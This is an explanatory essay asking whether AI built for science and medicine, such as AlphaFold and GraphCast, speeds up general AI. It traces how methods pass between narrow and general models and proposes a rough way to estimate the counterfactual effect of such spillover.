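# Whether AI built for science and medicine speeds up general AI

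## The claim that some AI work is safe to speed up

Artificial intelligence for science and medicine includes systems that predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, propose new materials or read medical scans. Many of these are domain models, which are built and trained for a single field and cannot work outside it. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids.

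A frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It can write software, summarise a contract, work through a proof and discuss the chemistry of a protein, though nobody built it for any one of those jobs.

Many people who think frontier models are advancing too fast still want the cures and discoveries that AI may bring. Domain models seem to offer a solution, because governments and companies could develop models like AlphaFold as fast as they like while holding back general AI. This plan may not work if progress on domain models also speeds up general AI. It might, since both come from the same research field, run on the same kinds of chips and use many of the same methods.

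### What the two kinds of model have in common

Almost all of today's AI consists of neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. In training, the computer scores the output, makes small changes to the weights that would raise the score, and repeats this a vast number of times. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls a system narrow if it learns one task or a small family of tasks and needs retraining for anything else, and general-purpose if it can also do things that nobody trained it to do. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the campaigning Future of Life Institute, classes AlphaFold as narrow. The boundary is not sharp, though, since his table lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several different games, as general-purpose.

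A neural network's architecture is its layout, meaning which parts it has and how information passes between them. Today's language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose input is made of tokens, which are small pieces of text, image or sound. Each token can draw on every other through attention, a calculation of how much each token matters to each of the others. The arithmetic is the same whatever the tokens represent, so a design used in one field is easy to use in another.

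Developers train frontier models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a large amount of data, token by token. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries things, receives a reward when it does well, and adjusts. Developers can use versions of both to train domain models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Aguirre estimated that the leading general models of early 2025 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to train. Narrow systems, including some that beat every human at their task, are trained with well under the compute limits that Aguirre wants governments to impose.

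### Who wants to speed up what

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI models in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which opens with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Slowing AI could delay those cures. Two months later Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, begged researchers to abandon general superintelligence. Ralston answered the objection that people would die as a result by pointing to AlphaFold and self-driving cars, arguing that specialised models can save lives without the dangerous capabilities.

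Ralston makes this claim in a few sentences, while Aguirre argues it at length, starting from three properties of an AI system: autonomy (how far it acts without human direction), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how good it is at them). The least worrying systems in Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future* are strong in one of the three. An auction-bidding bot acts without human direction but can only bid. A small language model can discuss any topic, but not very well. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is superb at one board game. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre wants major efforts to manage them. Aguirre rules out only systems that combine all three. The rest are Tool AI, a wider class than domain models because it includes general systems that stay under firm human control.

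Aguirre claims only that Tool AI lacks the built-in danger of a general, autonomous and superhuman system, not that it is safe. The chapter compares Tool AI to a chainsaw, which can still hurt people, and the general system to a pet tiger. Aguirre has since held to this position in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an interview that also covers liability, access limits and international cooperation.

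Aguirre thinks the world would give up little by forgoing general AI, because medicine already has doctors and biologists, who need better instruments more than they need replacements. Cures would come later, and the chapter acknowledges that delay as a real loss. The loss may be larger than Aguirre allows. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed industries that did not exist yet, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. If the many steps between discovery and delivery are what hold medicine back, a better protein model would speed up only one of them. A general agent that could work on every step would speed up many, but people fear it because of that same breadth.

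Under a stronger version of the claim, a pause would cover only AI that speeds up AI, meaning systems that do machine-learning research, design AI chips or write code for the next model. On this view, these systems are dangerous because they might set off recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. People could still use AI to study proteins, prove mathematical conjectures and even write ordinary commercial software.

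The argument for this claim is that AI progress is uneven because models get good at whatever their training data and practice tasks cover. Companies now spend heavily on practice tasks for coding and AI research. If a pause banned those tasks, companies might spend the money on biology or materials instead, and for some years science could move faster than it would without a pause. They would also still have a business, which would give them less reason to cheat. One untested guess is that training a model only on biology, with as much data and compute as a frontier model uses, would make it ten to a hundred times better at biology but still bad at AI research. Supporters concede that enforcement is the weak point, because inspectors would have to know what goes into every large training run, and companies could claim that exercises in AI research also help their biology models.

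All these proposals apply an older idea to AI. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) took its model from climate policy, in which governments have sped up low-emission technologies to limit the harm from polluting ones. It proposed that a similar approach could work elsewhere, by delaying or halting technologies that raise a risk and advancing those that defend against it, make the risky technologies safer or replace them. A post announcing the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had sketched the idea in 2002. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, so the aim is to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).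 In both versions, the approach requires someone to be able to foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, which Sandbrink and colleagues found is sometimes possible.

Domain models might substitute for general AI as clean energy does for fossil fuels. But a better way to train a weather model might also improve a general model like Claude, whereas a wind turbine does not make a coal plant more efficient.

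### Side effects on general capabilities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) examines a version of this problem in AI safety research. A researcher trying to improve a measure of safety can improve that measure alone or make the whole model more capable, which also raises the safety score. The paper calls the unplanned gain in general ability a capabilities externality. One of its examples is training language models on users' preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so a project labeled as safety work can make models smarter.

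Their remedy is a questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own papers, and six of its questions deal with general capabilities. The researcher explains how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and then has to take the other side and name a way in which it could hasten them. Four boxes to tick follow:

- Does the work make progress on tasks that ordinary capabilities research already pursues?
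- Does it help with general aims? The list is long and includes prediction, efficiency, scalability, data compression, reasoning and planning.
- Among people, does skill at the task go with general cognitive ability or education?
- Does the safety gain come with, or because of, a gain in other capabilities?

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote these questions for safety research, but they fit a protein or weather model well enough if "science" replaces "safety". The box for general aims is then the hardest to leave empty. A more accurate rain forecast does not advance prediction in general, but a way to train the forecasting model with less compute might well advance efficiency, as might software that lets it run on more chips.

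They also recommend applying the new method to a model and checking whether its score on an ordinary test, such as classifying the photographs in ImageNet, rises along with its safety score. This check mostly fails for domain models such as AlphaFold, which has no ImageNet score. Any externality lies in the methods, data, tools and people behind the model, and it appears only when somebody carries them over to a general model.

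### Spillover and danger are separate matters

Whether work on domain models speeds up general AI is a separate question from whether keeping a model to one domain limits the harm it can do. People often answer one as if it settled the other. A model that designs viruses might contribute nothing to any frontier model and still help someone start an epidemic. A program that plays a board game can hurt nobody, but its makers may publish a training method that every frontier developer then adopts.

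Aguirre's three properties are about harm. They don't help predict spillover, the gain in general AI that results from work done for one domain, because a published method is neither autonomous nor intelligent, yet anyone can read and use it. The bolder proposal also overlooks spillover. Even if its supporters are right that a giant biology model would never start doing AI research by itself, the engineers who built it would still have learned a good deal about training giant models, and they could use that knowledge in other jobs. Aguirre describes a loop in which success with AI brings in investment, talent and competition, but doesn't ask whether success in protein science has the same effect.

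### Why use is not enough, and what to measure

The obvious way to look for spillover is to find an idea from domain work inside a frontier model, but finding one doesn't establish that the domain work sped up general AI. The idea may have come from general AI and only passed through the domain, an example of reverse flow, the movement of methods, models or people from general AI into a domain. Another group may have been weeks from the same discovery, or the idea may be one small part among hundreds.

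A method can be widely used and still make little difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to train a model towards answers they like, became a standard step in making chatbots. Yet Paul Christiano, who helped to develop it as safety research, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it had little effect on the commercial results of the time, because training a model to imitate good conversations worked nearly as well.

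What matters is the counterfactual effect: how much later general AI would have gained something had the domain work not happened. For a single idea, a rough estimate is

effect ≈ chance that frontier models use it × delay until others would have found it × its share of frontier progress during that delay.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a team that forecasts floods finds a way to make training more stable. There is a 20% chance that frontier developers adopt it, and someone else would have found it six months later. If developers adopt it, it accounts for 5% of frontier progress over those six months, so without it they would have ended up 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 months behind, or about nine days. Given the 20% chance of adoption, the expected speedup is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 months, or a little under two days.

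For comparison, a hypothetical architecture might have a 90% chance of adoption, be something nobody else would have found for two years, and account for a fifth of progress in that time. Its expected effect would be 0.9 × 24 × 0.2, or about 4.3 months. Both ideas would count as "used in frontier models", but the architecture would have about seventy times the effect of the other idea.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked examples already use each part of this reasoning, without the formula. In their sheet on a method for spotting unusual inputs, they say it could in principle help models choose what to learn from, but that there has been little crossover so far, which means a low chance of use. For a set of text games that test moral behaviour, the research team had rewritten part of a popular software library to make a language model run faster, but other tools already gave similar speed, so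 the delay was close to zero. Training on deliberately misleading inputs had improved some language models, but they describe this as a one-off gain with little more to come, which means a small share. These assessments are lenient, and Hendrycks was assessing his own papers in two of the three cases.

The delay, meaning how much later an advance would have come without the work, is the easiest number to fool oneself about. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one participant estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The reply was that ChatGPT caused a stir because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared a few months later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by Conjecture, an AI company that works on safety, lists "others would have done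 it soon" among its dangerous arguments and holds that a merely plausible case is not enough to justify advancing capabilities. The suspicion is reasonable because, if five groups are close to the same idea, each can truthfully report that its own contribution made almost no difference, even though the idea arrives early because all five were working on it. So for a whole field, such as AI for biology, the delay to estimate is how much later the advances would have come if the entire field had stayed away.

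The formula assumes that an idea raises the speed of progress for as long as rivals lack it. If an idea gives only a one-time saving, the head start vanishes once everyone has the idea. On the other hand, if better models help to build the next ones, a head start of a few days can grow. The formula also covers only ideas. Money, chips and trained people move between domain work and frontier work too, and estimating their effect requires estimating where they would have gone otherwise.

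## Which ideas AlphaFold and GraphCast took from general AI, and which they gave back

DeepMind has described AlphaFold and its weather model, GraphCast, in enough detail to look for spillover by tracing where each idea came from and who used it next.

### How AlphaFold 2 folds a protein

Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the protein's sequence of amino acids. In 2020 DeepMind entered the model in CASP14, a blind contest to predict unpublished protein structures. The model's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8 ångström.

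AlphaFold 2 starts from an alignment of sequences similar to the protein's own, which software finds by searching databases. Each row of the alignment is a protein and each column is a position in the chain. Positions that touch in the folded protein often mutate together, so columns that change together are a clue to which residues sit close. AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and gains little from more than 100.

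Alongside the alignment, the model keeps a pair table with a row and a column for every residue. The entry for residues i and j is a list of numbers describing how the two relate. A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, updates the alignment and the pair table together. In each block, the alignment feeds information into the pair table, and the pair table affects how much the columns of the alignment attend to one another.

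The pair table has to describe a shape that can exist. If residues i and j are each within 5 ångström of residue k, they cannot be 20 ångström apart, because distances obey the triangle inequality:

d(i,j) ≤ d(i,k) + d(k,j).

AlphaFold 2 therefore updates each pair by going through every possible third residue. In one version of this triangle update, the new information for the pair (i,j) is roughly

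Σₖ a(i,k) × b(j,k),

where a and b are numbers calculated from the table's entries for the other two sides of the triangle. Another version does a similar job with attention. Neither version enforces the inequality. They make it easy for the three sides of a triangle to affect each other, and the model learns the geometry in training. The price is a lot of arithmetic. A protein of 256 residues has about 65,000 entries in its pair table and nearly 17 million combinations of a pair with a third residue, and doubling the length multiplies the work by eight.

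Next, the structure module places the atoms. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point and moves them into position over eight rounds. The pieces don't have to stay joined while they move, so every part of the protein can adjust at once. The module calculates the moves using invariant point attention, in which each residue puts out several points in the space around it, and residues attend more to each other when their points lie close together. The calculation gives the same answer whichever way the protein is turned. AlphaFold 2 then feeds the finished structure back in and runs the whole network again, up to three more times, which is called recycling.

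AlphaFold's training was unusual in two ways. DeepMind hid or altered random entries in the alignments and trained the model to restore them as well as to predict structures. It also used a first version of the model to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new model from scratch on a mix of three-quarters predicted and one-quarter experimental structures. This method, called self-distillation, made the final model considerably more accurate.

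### Where the parts came from

Much of this came from general AI. Google had trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to restore hidden entries. Self-distillation follows noisy student training, which Google researchers had used to classify photographs more accurately. Axial attention, in which a model attends along the rows of a table and then its columns, came from computer vision. Jumper and colleagues relate recycling to methods from the same field.

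Protein researchers had borrowed from general AI before AlphaFold2. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the most advanced earlier methods, including the first AlphaFold, used residual networks, a common design for recognising images. These networks turned statistics about mutations into a map of likely distances within the protein, much as they would process a picture.

Some of AlphaFold 2's ideas came from protein science. *3 = 1 + 2*, a review of the field, points out that an earlier network, RGN, had already predicted structure directly from sequence. RGN's developer, Mohammed AlQuraishi, reviewed the AlphaFold 2 papers before publication and analysed the design in a blog post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. He thought an earlier protein-design network, the Structured Transformer, had probably inspired invariant point attention.

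That leaves the triangle updates, invariant point attention itself and the way the parts fit together as the main inventions. AlQuraishi counted enough new material for six or seven good machine-learning papers. He guessed that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to match AlphaFold 2 at protein prediction, though a friend of his had guessed two. Separate ideas inside AlphaFold 2 could have taken others much less time to develop. In at least one case the delay was close to zero, because a team at Facebook built a similar model for filling in alignments at about the same time.

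### Which parts mattered

DeepMind retrained AlphaFold 2 with parts removed and measured how far the scores fell, an experiment called an ablation. It tested these versions on 87 protein sections from CASP14 and 2,261 other protein chains. Jumper and colleagues concluded that many different mechanisms contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

Surprisingly, removing invariant point attention, the part that outsiders had discussed most before publication, made almost no difference as long as recycling stayed. When DeepMind removed both, accuracy dropped considerably. AlQuraishi took this to mean that either one can refine a rough structure. He also thought that removing recycling alone did little harm, but a commenter objected that one of the scores had fallen a lot, and Jumper and colleagues write that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy".

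The sequence databases follow the same pattern. Removing one large database lowered the average score by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Someone who tested only one removal at a time would conclude that neither database mattered much.

Estimates of an idea's share of progress, the last term in the formula for counterfactual effect, can go wrong in the same way. A part can look useless because another part does much the same job. The triangle updates, for example, come in two overlapping versions. A network with only one of them is still highly accurate, but a network with both is better.

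### What AlphaFold 3 kept

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the next version, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The alignment now goes through only four simple blocks, after which the model relies on the pair table for what it has learned from the related sequences. The 48 blocks that update the pair table, including their triangle updates, are largely unchanged.

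AlphaFold 3 replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module with diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In training, DeepMind added random noise to the true positions of the atoms and scored the model on recovering them. To predict a new structure, the model starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. Abramson and colleagues describe their approach as "relatively standard", and it has no special components to handle rotation. They made the change because small molecules don't fit a scheme built around amino acids, and because they had already seen that AlphaFold 2 lost only a little accuracy without most of the structure module's complexity.

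Diffusion, which AlphaFold 3 borrowed from image generation to place atoms, also brought a familiar problem from general AI, hallucination. The model would generate neat structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this by adding training examples from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which predicts such stretches as long, loose loops.

Other teams have kept the same half of the design that AlphaFold 3 kept:

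- *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) presents a model, Pairmixer, that learns about proteins through the multiplying version of the triangle update.
- In *SeedFold* (2025), researchers made the pair table wider, on the theory that its size was the main limit on folding models.
- Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*, still call triangle updates core operations. Their contribution is a cheaper substitute, whose cost grows only a little faster than the square of the protein's length instead of with its cube.
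- The blocks in *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) follow AlphaFold's treatment of pairs, but the sequence first goes through an ordinary six-layer transformer.

### Does protein folding need a special design?

In *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, a January 2025 interview, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) asked the head of Google DeepMind whether Google's general model, Gemini, would become the model for drug discovery too. Hassabis said it eventually would, but that biology still needed specialised systems on top of general-purpose algorithms. AlphaFold was not a straightforward use of transformers, he said, and "needs its own bespoke architecture". He expected many deep scientific problems to need specialised systems for a while, until general models become fully general.

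If Hassabis is right, that is mildly reassuring about spillover, because a part that only makes sense for proteins is unlikely to improve a chatbot. But he was describing what DeepMind had built, and the success of a custom design doesn't prove that a plain one would have failed.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, tested a plain one. They work at Apple, and their model has no alignment, no pair table and no triangle updates. It consists of standard transformer blocks and learns by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that is also common in image generation. In training, they mixed a true structure x with random noise ε,

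x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε,

where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the finished structure). The network sees the mixture and has to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. To fold a new protein, SimpleFold starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. To teach it that a rotated protein is still the same protein, Wang and colleagues simply rotated the training examples at random.

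The SimpleFold paper compares the model with others on two sets of proteins. In the results table, a score of 1 is a perfect match with the experimental structure. Meta's ESMFold has a pair table like AlphaFold's but replaces the alignment with a protein language model, a transformer trained on protein sequences as if they were text.

| Model | Alignment | Pair table | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 harder proteins) |
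|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | yes | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | no | yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | no | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | no | no | 0.803 | 0.611 |

On the easier set, the large SimpleFold gets about 97% of AlphaFold 2's score, which supports Apple's case. On the harder set it gets about 85%. That gap is probably due more to the missing alignment than to the missing triangles, since ESMFold also has no alignment and does slightly worse than SimpleFold on those proteins. Comparing SimpleFold with ESMFold is therefore a fairer test of the pair table, and the plain design does about as well in that comparison. SimpleFold also improves considerably with size, especially on the harder proteins.

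SimpleFold's training data weaken the conclusion that folding doesn't need special parts. The model learned from about 160,000 experimental structures and almost nine million predicted ones from public databases that AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold had filled. It also takes in the output of ESM2, a large protein language model that Meta had already trained. A plain transformer can learn folding from nine million examples, but models with special parts produced nearly all of them.

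Jumper and colleagues argued that building physics and geometry into AlphaFold 2 let it learn more efficiently from the limited experimental data. SimpleFold is consistent with that. The specialized parts seem to have made up for a shortage of data, and they became easier to do without once AlphaFold 2 had ended the shortage. A fairer test of whether they were needed from the start would be to train a plain transformer on experimental structures alone. That model would still have to beat the top score on CASP14, and SimpleFold scores well below it.

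SimpleFold brought ideas from language and image models into biology, even its method for telling the transformer where each residue sits in the chain. Ideas could also flow back, because a lab that trains giant plain transformers on proteins is doing something close to what frontier developers do. If it found a better way to train them, frontier developers could copy it far more easily than they could copy AlphaFold's triangle update.

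### GraphCast and later weather models

Weather services make forecasts by solving physical equations on supercomputers. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) instead trained a neural network, *GraphCast*, on 39 years of historical weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state is a grid of about a million points around the globe, 28 kilometres apart at the equator, with 227 numbers at every point for quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights.

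Points on a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so GraphCast does its main calculations on a more even mesh. The mesh starts as a 20-sided solid and is refined six times. Each refinement splits every triangular face into four and pushes the new corners out onto a sphere, which eventually gives 40,962 points spread almost evenly over the Earth. The model also keeps the long connections from the coarser versions, so information can cross an ocean in a few steps.

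The forecast then has three stages:

1. An encoder passes the weather from the grid to nearby points of the mesh.
2. In each of 16 rounds, every mesh point collects messages from the points it is connected to and updates its own numbers.
3. A decoder passes the result back to the grid as a change from the latest weather.

GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, feeding each prediction back in to make the next. To make the later steps more accurate, DeepMind scored the model over increasingly long runs during training, from one step up to twelve (three days of weather). Language models also feed their own output back in, one token at a time, but neither field needed to learn this from the other. Conventional weather programs already worked this way.

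GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, and it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. The European weather centre's leading single forecast, HRES, takes around an hour. GraphCast was more accurate than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and most of the combinations where it was less accurate were in the stratosphere.

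One objection is that the scoring favors blurry forecasts. When a storm's future position is uncertain, a model can lower its average error by spreading the storm over a wider area, and GraphCast's forecasts for later days are blurry. Lam and colleagues checked whether this explained GraphCast's lead by blurring both sets of forecasts by whatever amount gave the best score. GraphCast still scored better on 88% of the comparisons.

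GraphCast's basic design came from earlier work. DeepMind had already used graph networks, which pass messages between connected points, to simulate fluids and other physical systems. According to *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), the researcher Ryan Keisler had got impressive results from a graph network for weather only months before GraphCast. GraphCast mainly added the mesh with connections of every length.

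That mesh greatly reduces the computation. It has about 164,000 connections, counting the edges from all seven versions of the solid. If every point attended to every other, as in a transformer, the model would have to handle about 839 million pairs. GraphCast can leave out almost all of them because weather in one place depends mostly on weather nearby.

GraphCast's successors took more from general AI. GraphCast gives a single forecast, whereas GenCast gives many possible ones, so forecasters can see how likely a storm is. Google describes GenCast as a diffusion model that combines a graph network with a transformer, and reports that it beat the European centre's own set of forecasts on 96% of targets. A newer model, FGN, produces its range of forecasts by varying the network itself in ways learned during training. Google uses FGN in WeatherNext 2, which it calls its most advanced forecasting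 model.

DeepMind's GNoME, a system that proposes new crystals, uses graph networks from the same family as GraphCast's. Chemists have disputed how many of the proposed materials are new or useful. Hassabis told Albergotti that materials work was perhaps at "AlphaFold One level", and the first AlphaFold was not good enough to replace experiments. GNoME is therefore weaker evidence of what domain models can do for science.

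### Who took up AlphaFold 2

Biologists took up AlphaFold 2 quickly. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) used citations as a sign of use and linked 20.5% of the new protein structures deposited in 2024 to papers citing AlphaFold 2. The share was 38.7% for structures found by cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins, and 20.2% for those found with X-rays. Papers that cited AlphaFold 2 were also about three times as likely to study proteins that had no experimental structure.

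*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins that had a known structure before AlphaFold 2 with proteins that did not. Basic research on the second group grew by 15 to 40% relative to the first. Early drug research on those proteins did not rise, though the data are noisy and only three years had passed. Biologists kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate, often starting from AlphaFold's predictions. These results fit the worry that other steps are holding medicine back.

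In *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, Richardson (2026) reports that AlphaFold 2's reach through direct and indirect citations was growing faster after five years, when the reach of other major biology papers usually levels off. AlphaFold 2's effect on patents and clinical work was moderate and mixed.

These researchers looked at biology and medicine. Their findings show that thousands of scientists use AlphaFold's predictions, but not whether AI developers use its design. Citations are also a poor way to detect such use by developers, because a frontier developer can adopt an idea without publishing anything.

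### What general AI could have taken back

The table lists the main parts of AlphaFold and the weather models. Its last column gives later uses that the developers themselves have described.

| Part | Borrowed from | New in the domain model | Passed on to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring hidden entries | BERT, a language model | Use on aligned proteins, together with structure training | — |
| Triangle updates | Attention, for one of the two versions | The update through a third residue | AlphaFold 3, *SeedFold* and other protein models |
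| Invariant point attention | Attention, and earlier protein-design networks | Attention between points in space | Dropped from AlphaFold 3 |
| Recycling | Related methods in computer vision | Feeding whole predicted structures back in | *SeedFold* |
| Self-distillation | Noisy student training for images | Use on predicted protein structures | AlphaFold 3, in a modified form |
| Diffusion in AlphaFold 3 | Image generation | Use on atoms of any molecule | Other models of molecular complexes |
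| GraphCast's mesh | Graph networks for physical simulation | Long and short connections on one globe | — |
| Diffusion in GenCast | Image generation | Use on global weather | — |

Every model named in the last column is a scientific one. That can't settle whether general AI has adopted the new parts, since frontier developers say little about their designs. We can still ask how useful each part would be to them.

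Triangle updates are unlikely to be widely adopted in language models. Words in a text don't obey the triangle inequality, so the main reason for the update doesn't apply. The updates also take too much memory and computation. For a document of 100,000 tokens, the pair table would have ten billion entries, and one round of updates would process a thousand trillion combinations. The more efficient version from Moradzadeh and colleagues avoids most of that arithmetic, but it still needs the table.

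Invariant point attention needs objects with positions in space. It might help a system that handles three-dimensional scenes, but AlphaFold 3's developers found they could do without it even for molecules. GraphCast's mesh depends on knowing in advance which points are neighbours. Attention is useful for language because it works out the links afresh for each text, such as the link between a clause on page 40 of a contract and a definition on page 2.

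Self-distillation is the idea most likely to have passed from AlphaFold to general AI, because it has an obvious use there. In the interview with Albergotti, Hassabis discussed the shortage of fresh real-world data for training general models. He raised the option of synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generates, and said DeepMind had always made it in its work on games and in AlphaFold. So it is plausible that people at DeepMind learned something from AlphaFold about when a model can safely learn from its own output, and that they used it on Gemini.

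However, AlphaFold took the idea from image recognition, and Google's own researchers had already published it. In the formula for counterfactual effect, that means a high chance of use but a delay close to zero. AlphaFold could have added practical experience, such as how strictly to filter the predictions and how much real data to mix in, but the best settings for proteins may not suit text. AlphaFold 2 also gave quite reliable estimates of its confidence in a structure, while a language model that writes an essay has no equally good measure of whether the essay is right.

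## Network designs and optimisers that passed from narrow tasks into general models

The components designed specially for AlphaFold and GraphCast seem to have stayed in science. Other designs that began in narrow tasks passed into general AI, and one of them, the transformer, became the standard architecture for general models.

### The transformer, from translation

In June 2017 Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper about machine translation. The best translation systems of the time were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. This prevents a computer from processing all the words at once, and the memory loses details from long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had eased the memory problem in 2014 by adding attention, which let the network draw directly on every word of the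 original sentence. The Google team kept the attention and removed the recurrence.

In their design, the network calculates two lists of numbers for each token, a query q and a key k. The weight that token i gives to token j is

w(i,j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the lists. The weights add up to one, and token i takes in a mixture of the other tokens in those proportions. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, the largest version beat the best earlier systems on a standard English-to-German test by a clear margin.

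The Transformer's formula is not specific to German or to language, and the team planned to try images, audio and video next. OpenAI built the first GPT from the decoder half of the design in June 2018, and Google built BERT from the encoder half four months later.

A translation system is narrow by Aguirre's definition, so a policy that slowed only general AI in 2017 would have allowed the transformer, which was introduced for translation. This is a problem for the broad argument that speeding up any narrow AI is safe. It is weaker evidence against speeding up AI for science and medicine, because translation was already one of the main tests that language researchers used.

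### U-Net, from cells to pictures

U-Net started in biomedical research. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), at the University of Freiburg, wanted to outline cells in microscope images, which means giving every pixel a label. To label a pixel correctly, a network needs a wide view of the image, but widening the view usually blurs the detail. U-Net shrinks the image in steps to gather context, then enlarges it in steps towards its original size. At each size, a shortcut copies the detailed version from the shrinking half of the network to the enlarging half.

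For one contest, the Freiburg group had only 30 training images, which they bent and stretched at random to add variety. On images of HeLa cells, a common laboratory cell line, U-Net's outlines overlapped with the correct ones by 77.5%, compared with 46% for the next best method.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) needed a diffusion network that could take in a noisy picture and estimate the noise at every pixel. They used a U-Net, a design introduced in 2015 to outline cells in microscope images, and added some attention. In both tasks the output lines up with the input, and both the overall layout and the fine detail matter. Stable Diffusion, the popular image generator of 2022, also had a U-Net at its core.

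In December 2022 Peebles and Xie showed that a transformer could replace the U-Net in diffusion image generators. Their model cuts a compressed picture into patches and treats them as tokens. Many of the large image generators that followed use this design, and they now use other techniques from language models. For example, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) describes an image generator that takes both its layers and its optimiser from recent language models.

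U-Net, a network designed to outline cells, helped image generation for some years and was then replaced there. It never became a standard part of language models, which are the core of today's frontier systems. The delay without U-Net would probably also have been short, because Long, Shelhamer and Darrell had published a network with similar shortcuts, for labelling the pixels of photographs, six months earlier.

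### State-space models, from signals to text

Engineers have long used state-space models to track things that change over time, such as the position of an aircraft. The model keeps a memory h of fixed size and updates it with each new input x:

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ,  yₜ = C·hₜ.

Here y is the output, and A, B and C are tables of numbers. Each step of a state-space model takes the same amount of computation, however long the sequence is. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a million tokens need about 500 billion comparisons, while the state-space model needs a million updates.

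The hard part is choosing A so that the memory doesn't fade. In 2020 Gu, Dao and colleagues found a version of A, called HiPPO, that makes the memory a compressed summary of all the input so far. In 2021 they put it into a neural network and tested it partly by predicting patients' heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen from hospital sensor recordings. S4, from October 2021, made the calculation much faster. Gu, Goel and Ré tested it on raw speech, images fed in pixel by pixel, forecasting and text.

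S4 applies the same A and B whatever the input is. This suits heartbeat recordings, but in a sentence some words are far more important to remember than others. Mamba (Gu and Dao, December 2023) therefore lets each token affect how much the model writes into its memory and how much it forgets. Gu and Dao tested it on language, audio and DNA.

Large language models now use these layers alongside attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) introduced a family of open models that mix the two and can take in up to a million tokens. The largest has 550 billion parameters and, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), produces text five times as fast as other leading open models, at about the same accuracy.

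The same line of work may also have contributed to the 2.8-trillion-parameter model presented in *Kimi K3* (2026). Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, ranks it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it tested. The model replaces full attention in 69 of its 93 layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which uses a fixed-size memory. This method builds on gated delta networks, a 2024 design that its inventors presented as an improvement on Mamba's second version.

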